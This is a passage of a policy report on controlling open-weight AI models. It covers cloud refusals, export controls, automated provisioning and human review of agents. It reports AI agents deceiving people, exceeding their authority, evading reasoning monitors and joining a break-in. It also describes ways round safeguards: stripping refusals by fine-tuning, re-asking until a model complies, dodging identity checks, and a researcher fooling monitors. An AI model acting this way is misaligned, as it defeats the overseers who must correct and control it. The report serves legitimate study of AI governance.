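| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | A consumer graphics card with 24 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 118 GB | Two 80 GB chips |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 199 GB | Three 80 GB chips |
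| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | Five 80 GB chips, or in practice a server with eight |
| Largest model in the survey | 952 billion | 476 GB | A server with eight 80 GB chips |

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves computing time but not memory. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, for instance, uses 22 billion per token.

At $3 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,000 for 30 days. Most holders of the largest open models would have to rent such a server, so a cloud company could still refuse them. But a person with a good gaming computer needs nobody's approval to run a 31-billion-parameter model. Small models are also downloaded most often. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of downloads in Lambert and Brand's data.

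### How durable are the safeguards?

Many of a closed model's safeguards lie outside its weights. The developer can monitor conversations, block dangerous requests with a separate program and ban users, but none of these measures applies to a copy on somebody's private machine. The main safeguard left is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse easily. A small fine-tuning job costs only a few dollars.

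People who hold a model's weights may not need to retrain it to get past its refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but complied after the testers asked again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without objecting.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This should be harder to undo, because someone with the weights would have to teach the model something new instead of only removing its refusals. They could still do it if they had the right data. AISI concludes that no current method guarantees safety, but that combining methods could meaningfully reduce the risk.

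A safeguard survives in a lineage only if holders keep it at each generation. One person can remove it and publish the altered model, and thousands of others can then download that version without any technical skill. Anyone can also publish a safer variant, but nobody has to switch to it.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open models argue that releasing weights gives people more control over AI. Outsiders can inspect an open model themselves, but with a closed one they depend on what its developer chooses to reveal, as with METR's redacted review of Anthropic. AISI's Model Transparency team does research that requires access to weights. But the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone are not enough to study a model properly. Without the training data and code, users inherit design decisions that they cannot fully examine.

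Open models also give customers an alternative to the large closed developers, often at a lower price. One of AISI's long cyber tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Customers who can switch to a cheaper model have more power to punish a supplier for bad behaviour. But Kulveit and colleagues' warning still applies, because cheaper rivals also make it harder for a careful developer to hold back.

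The strongest argument for openness is that no single company or government can take an open model away from everyone, as it could with a closed model like GPT-4o. Rai reports that in the summer of 2026, a brief ban cut off overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Countries that can run open models on their own hardware are less exposed to such decisions, which is one reason South Korea is paying for national models. If a few companies held all capable models, whoever controlled those companies could decide how everyone else used AI.

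Open release gives each holder firm control over one copy but leaves everybody with less control over the copies as a whole. That is better if the main danger is that a government or company will abuse a monopoly, and worse if the main danger is a harmful trait that spreads. Inspection only partly helps with the second danger. If researchers found a serious flaw in every Qwen model and the owners of 90 per cent of the derivatives replaced theirs, about 15,000 flawed derivatives would remain.

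### What can people still do?

Hosting platforms can remove a model or refuse to list it. Since so many developers rely on Hugging Face, removal there would slow a model's spread. It would not affect copies already downloaded, and other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, could still offer the files. Licences can restrain large companies that fear lawsuits, but the family-tree study suggests that many smaller developers ignore them or do not read them.

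Publishers have more influence before they release the weights. They can offer a model through their own service, study how people use it and publish the weights only if they find no serious problem. Moonshot announced a release date for Kimi K3's weights before publishing them, and AISI planned to test the model once the weights were public. Outside tests can prevent harm more effectively before release, while the publisher can still withhold the weights.

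A developer can also keep a model closed permanently. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with their best systems, and even Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through online services. A company that stops publishing cannot recall its earlier models, but developers tend to move to newer ones. Hugging Face reports that developers' engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Meta released few open models in the year to March 2026, and Llama's share of new derivatives fell from 44 per cent in August 2024 to 11 per cent in February 2026.

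Llama's decline did not reduce the supply of open models, because developers moved to Qwen. By August 2026, Meta and Nvidia had released new open models to compete with Qwen.

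## Can many cloud providers and governments enforce one refusal?

Most people who want to run a large open model have to rent the chips, so a cloud company can still refuse them. But there are many cloud companies, and a customer refused by one can try another. If a refusal works only when every provider joins in, its success depends on the laxest provider. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

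### The weakest-link problem

The term comes from the theory of public goods, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they helped to pay for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain:

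X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as the largest contribution, because one person's success is enough for everybody.

A joint refusal by cloud providers can keep an AI system from running only if every provider enforces it. If 99 providers screen their customers carefully and one doesn't, the system can run at that one. How much compute it can use depends on the combined capacity of all the providers that accept it.

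Hirshleifer's main conclusion is that people undersupply a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, because nobody can leave the work to others. Anyone who contributes less reduces what everyone gets, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly supported it.

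That incentive depends on trusting the other contributors, however. Suppose each of 100 providers refuses a given system with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one accepts it is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634, or about 63 per cent

The chance that the other 99 providers all refuse is only 37 per cent. A provider's own careful screening is therefore wasted nearly two times in three, and it may decide not to pay for it. To reduce the chance that at least one provider accepts to 5 per cent, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 0.9995.

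### The unilateralist's curse

A provider with good intentions might also accept a dangerous system. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which everybody wants the common good but any member can act alone. If each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for the cloud providers. In one of the paper's examples, a single person would make the mistake about 16 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of four people would make it is about 50 per cent.

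The same reasoning applies when any member of a group can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed dead. The weakest-link problem is broader than the unilateralist's curse because the provider that breaks a joint refusal may be greedy or careless rather than mistaken.

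Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their evidence and require more of it before acting alone. They calculate that if the true value of an action and the errors in people's estimates of it both have a standard deviation of 1, a person should act only when their own estimate exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four. Under this advice, a cloud company that is the only one willing to host a system would ask what the others had noticed.

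Deferring to the majority also has a downside. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted without general consent have mostly done good, and that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. A host that keeps a banned newspaper online breaks a joint refusal in the same way as one that accepts a dangerous AI system.

### Why the 63 per cent can mislead

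The 63 per cent depends on the providers deciding independently, which they rarely do. They buy fraud-detection services from the same companies, read the same warnings and obey the same laws. In each of the following cases, providers refuse the system 99 per cent of the time on average:

| How 100 providers decide | Chance that at least one accepts |
|---|---|
| All follow a single decision | 1% |
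| A shared blacklist stops 90% of such systems, and each provider independently refuses 90% of the rest | 10% |
| Each decides independently | 63% |
| 99 always refuse and one always accepts | 100% |

The average refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a refusal will hold. One provider whose business model is to serve customers without vetting them matters more than occasional lapses at the other 99.

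A provider that accepts a system can still run only as many copies as its chips allow. With 5,000 data-centre chips, it could run at most 5,000 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, at one chip each, or 625 copies of GLM-5.2, at eight chips each. The system would keep running there, but its share of all AI use would fall as the rest of the market grew.

A lax provider could raise this ceiling by buying more chips. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and earns $2 an hour after electricity and upkeep. It pays for itself in 15,000 hours, or about 21 months, and the provider could then double its capacity from its own income. But it can do so only if someone will sell it the chips.

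### Who holds the chips?

The power to refuse compute is spread over several kinds of business:

| Holder | What it can refuse | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia and Huawei | New chips | Take back chips that it has sold |
| The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Accounts on their own machines | Stop a customer from going elsewhere |
| Smaller clouds that specialise in AI chips, known as neoclouds | The same, on fewer machines | Easily afford to turn away a large customer |
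| Marketplaces that rent out other people's spare chips | A listing or a renter's account | See everything that runs on the owners' machines |
| Private owners | The use of their own chips | Affect anybody else's |

There are few chip makers but far more hosts, many of them small. In its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition, a trade body for cloud companies, data centres and web hosts, describes most of its members as small or medium-sized businesses.

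Chips have also spread across borders, partly because of attempts to restrict them. In the early 2020s the United States tightened limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose among the world's top importers, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. Companies there built data centres and rented computing time to Chinese customers, who could not lawfully buy the chips but apparently could lawfully rent them. The weakest-link problem therefore applies to countries too, since one government's refusal moved demand to other countries.

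China is also making more of its own chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators (chips designed for AI) within China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Shipment counts don't measure how powerful each chip is, so these figures can't be compared directly with Nvidia's sales. But they do mean that Washington and Nvidia together could not cut off everyone's supply, so a worldwide refusal would also need Beijing's agreement.

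### What a cloud provider checks

Cloud providers have several ordinary ways of refusing a customer:

- Customer identification: the provider asks who is opening the account and may demand documents.
- Payment screening: banks and card companies block stolen cards and people under sanctions.
- Terms of service: the contract forbids uses such as hacking, and the provider can close the account of anyone who breaks it.
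- Abuse takedown: an outsider complains, and the provider investigates and switches off the machine.
- Export controls: the law forbids the sale of certain chips, or access to them, to certain customers.

An AI agent can avoid identity and payment checks by using services, such as Conway Cloud, that accept cryptocurrency and don't require identification. Its owner can also pass the checks for it by opening an account in their own name.

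All these checks also identify customers better than they identify AI systems. A provider can compare a name with a list of banned people, but it would struggle to tell which model runs on a private machine. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a digital fingerprint of the original file no longer matches. An agent defined by text files is even harder to recognise, because it can change its own text. In the example of the 100 providers, each can refuse "a given system" only if it can recognise that system.

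### Rented chips in US law

The United States has tried for years to make cloud companies check their customers. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that runs export controls, explained that the rule would also have covered the providers' foreign resellers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still described the rule as a proposal in March 2025.

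The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, a careless provider could report nothing.

Renting chips remotely was mostly outside export controls until late 2026. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the rules covered the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer in China who rents a chip in Malaysia has not moved the chip. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the Bureau of Industry and Security power over such rentals, but the Senate had still not voted on it in July. The think tank IAPS supported the bill but warned in *Remote Access Security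 Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defined cloud services too narrowly.

BIS then acted without waiting for the Senate. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

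The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule adds together "linked data centers" that share workloads, so companies cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between them.

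National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes two features that go further than earlier controls:

- A data centre that already has the chips must get permission if it later starts renting them to the restricted companies. Those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Chip sellers must keep records of how the data centre checks its own customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the problem before going ahead.

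The second feature is more relevant to joint refusals. It makes the chip seller's decision depend on how the data centre screens its customers, so a host that doesn't screen them may have trouble buying more chips. This gives hundreds of separate hosts the same reason to be careful, which makes their decisions less independent and closer to a single decision.

However, the rule has a large gap as a check on AI reproduction. The 750 chips below the threshold could run 750 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model or 93 of GLM-5.2. Renting the chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $1.6 million for 30 days. The rule also depends on a customer's nationality, not on what its AI systems do, so it might require a licence for a harmless Chinese system but would not for a dangerous American one. BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, but it set no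 test for how a system behaves.

### A government with divided views

The US government did not act as one body in controlling AI chips. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). In announcing the November rule, the department noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release (BIS, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

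A court might also limit the rule. BIS had earlier advised that export controls did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers from Congress. BIS now says its 2023 rules already banned renting computing capacity to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals significant but contestable.

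Meanwhile, Congress was moving towards stricter laws. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The Match Act would limit sales of chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. None was yet law, though Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

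### Europe and China

The European Union relies more on action after a complaint. Its Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to provide a way to report illegal content and to act on the reports. The act also requires online marketplaces to identify the traders who sell through them, but it puts no similar duty on companies that rent out servers. The EU's AI Act places its main duties on those who develop, sell or use AI systems, so a cloud company does not take them on merely by renting out a machine.

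China's Cybersecurity Law requires real-name registration for many online services, and the state has far more power to make a domestic cloud company close an account. But these powers do not mean Beijing would help enforce an American refusal. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Beijing has repeatedly denounced the three US bills as attempts to weaponize trade and technology. The two governments could still agree to refuse a system that threatened both. So far, though, American controls on compute aim mainly to keep it from China, which gives China a reason to build a supply that nobody else can cut off.

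### Can governments track the chips?

An export licence fails if the buyer secretly passes the chips on. BIS considers the risk of diversion high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so it now requires licences for advanced chips sent there, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting rules. It has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, for possible export violations. The investigation doesn't prove smuggling, but it shows that the seller's checks at the time of sale had not established where the chips would end up or who would use them.

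The Chip Security Act would require a way to locate exported chips or monitor stocks of them. According to Townhall, the chip industry's trade association called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had made similar objections. Yet in the week that congressional leaders agreed on the bill, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are for government audits. This suggests that tracking is at least partly practical, though the announcement does not show how hard it would be for a customer to fool the software.

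Even perfect tracking would show only where a chip is. A chip that stays in its registered data centre in Thailand can run any model its operator allows. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use has the same limit. Both would help governments find large chip holders, and governments could then require those holders to screen customers.

### How fast must a host act?

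A provider that accepts a system by mistake can still remove it later, so the 63 per cent is only the chance of getting in. The speed of removal matters for an agent that must cover its own costs. If every new start at another host costs $150, the imaginary agent with a surplus of $12 a day needs 12.5 days at each one to break even. Hosts that acted on complaints within 12 days would slowly bankrupt it, even if it could always find another host.

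The agent needs far less time at each host, only two days, if it keeps its customers and only has to spend $24 to set up a new server. It could also keep a second copy running elsewhere so that it would lose no sales in a takedown.

Removal within days or weeks seems realistic when a provider cooperates. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin et al., 2019) reports that 92 per cent of Mirai infections were removed within 14 days, but only among a small group of infected customers whom a single internet provider had quarantined. Mirai was also recognisable, hardly anyone wanted it on their devices, and those customers were not paying the provider to keep it there. A host that profits from a customer has a reason to answer complaints slowly, and an agent that behaves well may attract no complaints.

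### Cloud providers as regulators

Some researchers want governments to use this layer of businesses deliberately. Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are detectable, their owners can exclude people from them, regulators can count the chips, and the supply chain is highly concentrated. Governments could use compute to see who is building powerful AI, influence who gets the resources, and enforce rules.

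*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers in regulating AI. They would secure AI systems against theft, keep records for governments, verify what customers report about their work, and enforce rules by limiting or cutting off access. The paper argues that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data. They could use information they largely have already, such as how many chips a job uses and for how long, to estimate the job's size and tell whether it is training a model or running one.

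That works best for large training runs, which are rare and easy to spot. A running copy of a small model looks much like any other small job. The proposals would therefore strengthen control over successor models at the frontier, where control is already strongest, and do less to control copies and text-defined agents.

Screening every customer for small jobs would be expensive and intrusive. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom are running a system it wants to refuse. A test that catches 99 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99 customers correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. Staff would have to investigate them all, perhaps by looking at private work. A large company can spread that cost over many customers, but a small host might have to close or sell the business.

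Customers who dislike the checks may also go elsewhere. In the Townhall article, a congressman who voted for strict export controls on satellites in 1998 says that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and that American industry suffered. He fears the same will happen with AI chips. He argues against the three bills as a whole and doesn't estimate how many customers would leave. If customers did move to Chinese chips, American rules would reach fewer of the world's data centres.

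Sastry and colleagues also warn that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. A government able to cut off a dangerous AI everywhere could also cut off a political opponent. The brief ban on overseas access to Fable 5 has already given other countries a reason to want computing that no foreign government can switch off.

### What a few large holders could achieve

An agreement among a few companies avoids much of the weakest-link problem. If each company independently has a 99 per cent chance of refusing a system, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 5 per cent with five companies, compared with 63 per cent with a hundred. Five companies can also share evidence, investigate one another's mistakes and agree on a common test.

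Suppose five providers hold 80 per cent of the world's AI capacity and all refuse a certain system. Another 95 providers share the remaining 20 per cent equally, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of accepting it. At least one will almost certainly accept, since the chance that all 95 refuse is about 1 in 22,000. But on average only 2 per cent of the world's capacity would be open to the system. The five large providers could keep it rare and deny its owners the big connected clusters needed to train a frontier successor, but they could not eliminate it or stop it from changing while it ran on other providers' machines.

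The agreement would also have to survive competition. In this example each large holder has 16 per cent of world capacity, so one that broke the agreement would give the system access to eight times as much compute as all the lax small providers together do on average. A holder would be most tempted to break it when the system was popular and the system's owners were willing to pay well. Competition law might also prevent rivals from agreeing on whom to refuse, unless a government required or permitted it.

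## Who approves new copies when software runs the data centre?

A cloud company that has agreed not to run an AI system still has to notice when somebody requests another copy of it. Software handles most such requests. It allocates machines to the customer and starts programs on them, a process called provisioning that often takes minutes and needs no staff. People control provisioning mainly through budgets and rules they set in advance.

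### How a request becomes a running copy

Suppose an online shop wants to rent machines for a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Its request typically passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Where a person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Software checks the customer's details and opens an account | Somebody at the shop signs up, and the cloud company's staff may look at suspicious cases |
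| Quota | The account receives a limit on how many chips it can rent | Staff may review a request for a large increase |
| Payment | Software checks the card or credit balance | The shop decides how much to spend |
| Scheduling | A program called a scheduler finds a machine with enough free chips and memory | Usually nobody |
| Start | The machine loads the weights and tests whether the chatbot responds | Nobody, unless the test keeps failing |
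| Automatic scaling | Software adds or removes copies as demand changes | An engineer sets the target and the maximum in advance |

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source program for running software on many machines, can work out the number of copies with a simple formula:

copies wanted = current copies × current load / target load, rounded up

If the shop has 40 copies that should each handle 60 conversations an hour, and traffic rises to 90 an hour each, the formula gives 40 × 90/60 = 60 copies. If the engineer has set a maximum of 50, the software stops at 50. When traffic falls, it removes copies. The engineer may have chosen the target and the maximum months earlier, and may be asleep when the software starts a new copy.

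Automatic scaling can also favour a trait that nobody has examined. Suppose the shop tests two chatbots on equal numbers of customers. People talk to the chattier one for 12 minutes on average and to the other for 8, so the software runs 50 per cent more copies of the first. The software responds only to load, which could be higher because customers enjoy the conversation or because they are struggling to get an answer.

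A fixed budget also authorises more copies as running costs fall. At $22.50 an hour, the cost of Anthropic's research agents, $100,000 a month pays for six agents working nonstop. At MiniMax's claimed $1 an hour, it pays for 138. A manager who approved the budget when agents were expensive may never have considered running that many.

### Thousands of agents under one decision

In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on a single mathematical problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's staff directed them. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and some easier problems.

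Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's staff concluded that the related Navier–Stokes problem was the most promising and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. They used a separate tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the other groups. About 88 hours after the first agents started, one group produced a solution.

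People chose the problems, wrote the prompts and decided where to move the agents. They also approved the cost, which executives put in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). When a further trained version of the model became available during the work, they switched thousands of agents to the new weights with a single decision.

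Nobody could have followed what each of the 10,000 agents was doing. They exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, about 270 per agent. A person reading one message every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than ten months to read them all. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout, as it does in all its evaluations of frontier models.

Anthropic runs even more agents for its everyday work. Raj reports that at any time in August 2026, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, they made more than a billion decisions that month, which works out to about 370 a second. Checking each one for ten seconds would have required more than 17,000 full-time reviewers.

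Anthropic instead has a program screen every action before it happens, usually within seconds. The program blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards. Raj reports that about 100,000 transcripts a week are flagged for further review and that about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in every 2,000 flagged, reach a person.

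These figures cover all kinds of action, few of which would have started a new copy. They come from Anthropic itself and include only what its monitors caught. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well, that the monitors miss a lot, or both.

### What cloud firms let agents do

Cloud firms now let agents open accounts, buy services, deploy software and repair faults. An agent does this with a credential, such as a secret key, that its owner or the cloud firm issued. The cloud service checks whether the credential permits the action. This check does not normally depend on whether a person or an agent sent the request, so an agent with the right key can start a server as easily as an engineer can.

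The owner can limit what the key allows. It might let an agent restart a failed server but not rent a new one, or rent up to five servers of one type but not raise its own spending limit. The restriction on raising its own limit matters most for reproduction, because an agent that can change its own quota, budget or permissions can remove the limits that people approved, and every later step will look authorised.

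Independent evidence suggests that agents are good at this sort of work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR found that, where progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one test, MirrorCode, they recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Starting a server is also easy to verify, by checking whether the new copy responds. METR did not measure how reliably agents manage a cloud account for months, which involves judging which services are worth paying for.

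Owners who give an agent broad permissions save time because they don't have to approve each step. They can ask the agent to check with them before doing anything risky, but this protects them only if they read what they approve.

### How carefully do people check agents' requests?

The best data on how often people approve an AI's requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

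A high approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless. Anthropic points out that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. If 97 per cent of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of them. The question is whether people stop the dangerous ones, and Anthropic tested this by showing people commands that they should have blocked. The technology blog Hyrax gives the results:

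| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 937 | 89% |

People blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The rate for a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and unsafe, stayed flat.

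Many users stop checking individual requests. New users let Claude Code proceed without asking in about 20 per cent of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber puts the share at more than 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions of experience. Some of them have presumably learned which tasks are safe to leave unsupervised. The Decoder notes that experienced users also set more ambitious tasks, so the rise is not necessarily due to fatigue.

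In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode in which Claude makes these decisions on the user's behalf. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, safeguards check each action before it runs. The company made the mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August, and says the mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan still have to switch it on.

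Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour this result. Customers in auto mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes, and a model that can run for hours unattended is worth more to them. The testers may also have taken less care than people protecting their own computers. But these biases would have to be very large to reverse the difference between 13.6 and 89 per cent.

Adding a person to the classifier would not help much either. If the two made independent mistakes, together they would miss about 9.5 per cent of dangerous commands (0.864 × 0.11), compared with 11 per cent for the classifier alone. At the detection rate people achieved late in a session, the two would miss 10.5 per cent.

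An 89 per cent block rate is still weak protection against an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt independently had an 11 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of 20 dangerous commands would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Claude Code therefore returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A person who knows about three blocked actions in a row will probably read the next request more closely than a routine one that follows fifty others.

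People seem to review plans more carefully than single commands. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Plans leave more room for disagreement, and many rejections probably concern style or design, not danger. Still, the gap is some support for asking people to approve a budget or a maximum number of copies instead of each new server, because those decisions come up rarely and have obvious consequences.

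Individual checks are also becoming harder to staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. GitHub, where most programmers store their code, was receiving 275 million changes a week by mid-2026, about 14 times its average for 2025. If the number of human reviewers has not grown to match, each reviewer must read far more changes or leave more of them unread.

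### Could agents start copies inside an AI company?

METR's assessment also covered the most direct way for software to bypass these approvals, which is to start copies on its developer's machines. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down, because they were much worse at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an opponent's actions than at engineering.

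When faced with hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR did not use "motive" to mean that they were plotting to take over, and it knew of no case outside artificial test scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. But an agent could start extra copies simply because they would help with its task.

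The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes. The most advanced models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and the companies can read it, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do what its researcher had done.

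That protection depends on models continuing to reason in readable language and on someone checking that reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests, so the safeguard may already be weaker than METR found.

METR concluded that a company could shut down a rogue deployment, but that conclusion applies to the models of early 2026 and may not hold for their successors. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Lo and Zhao note that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. The agents showed more coordination than people might have expected from METR's findings a few months earlier.

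### What the physical data centre still needs from people

Software can start copies only on chips that somebody has installed, powered and cooled. Some of this work is automated too. Google has used AI to adjust the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018, and operators can take over. When a machine fails, software can often detect the fault and restart the machine's work on another one.

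In 2024, Meta described training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. The job had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. Software handled almost all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Technicians still have to replace broken parts.

Refusing to replace parts would stop a system slowly, whereas cutting the power would stop it immediately. Faulty chips caused about 30 per cent of Meta's interruptions. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 5 per cent of its chips a year, and roughly three-quarters would have remained after five years. Pumps, power supplies and network equipment also fail, so a neglected data centre would probably stop sooner than it would from chip failures alone.

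People have much firmer control over expansion. Building a data centre requires land, permits, construction crews, transformers, chips and a grid connection. Agents can't supply these by sending commands to a cloud service. Agents can order equipment and draft applications, but people still do most of the physical work and grant the permits.

In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause can prevent many copies of an AI model from running. A 100-megawatt data centre can hold about 71,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. That is enough for 71,000 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model or about 8,900 copies of GLM-5.2.

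A pause on new grid connections is a veto, since automatic scaling cannot use a data centre that has no electricity. But it leaves existing data centres running and does not distinguish a hospital's software from a self-directed agent. Developers can also run twice as many copies on their existing chips if they halve the computing power each copy needs. A state that wanted to use its grid to influence which systems spread would have to make approval depend on what the data centre runs, and then check that the operator kept to the agreement.

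### Why reliable AI could weaken human control

A few people with access can switch off a data centre, but judging which of its systems to switch off, and managing without them afterwards, takes much more skill. In an appendix to their paper, Lo and Zhao ask whether people would keep the ability to act without AI if keeping it were expensive.

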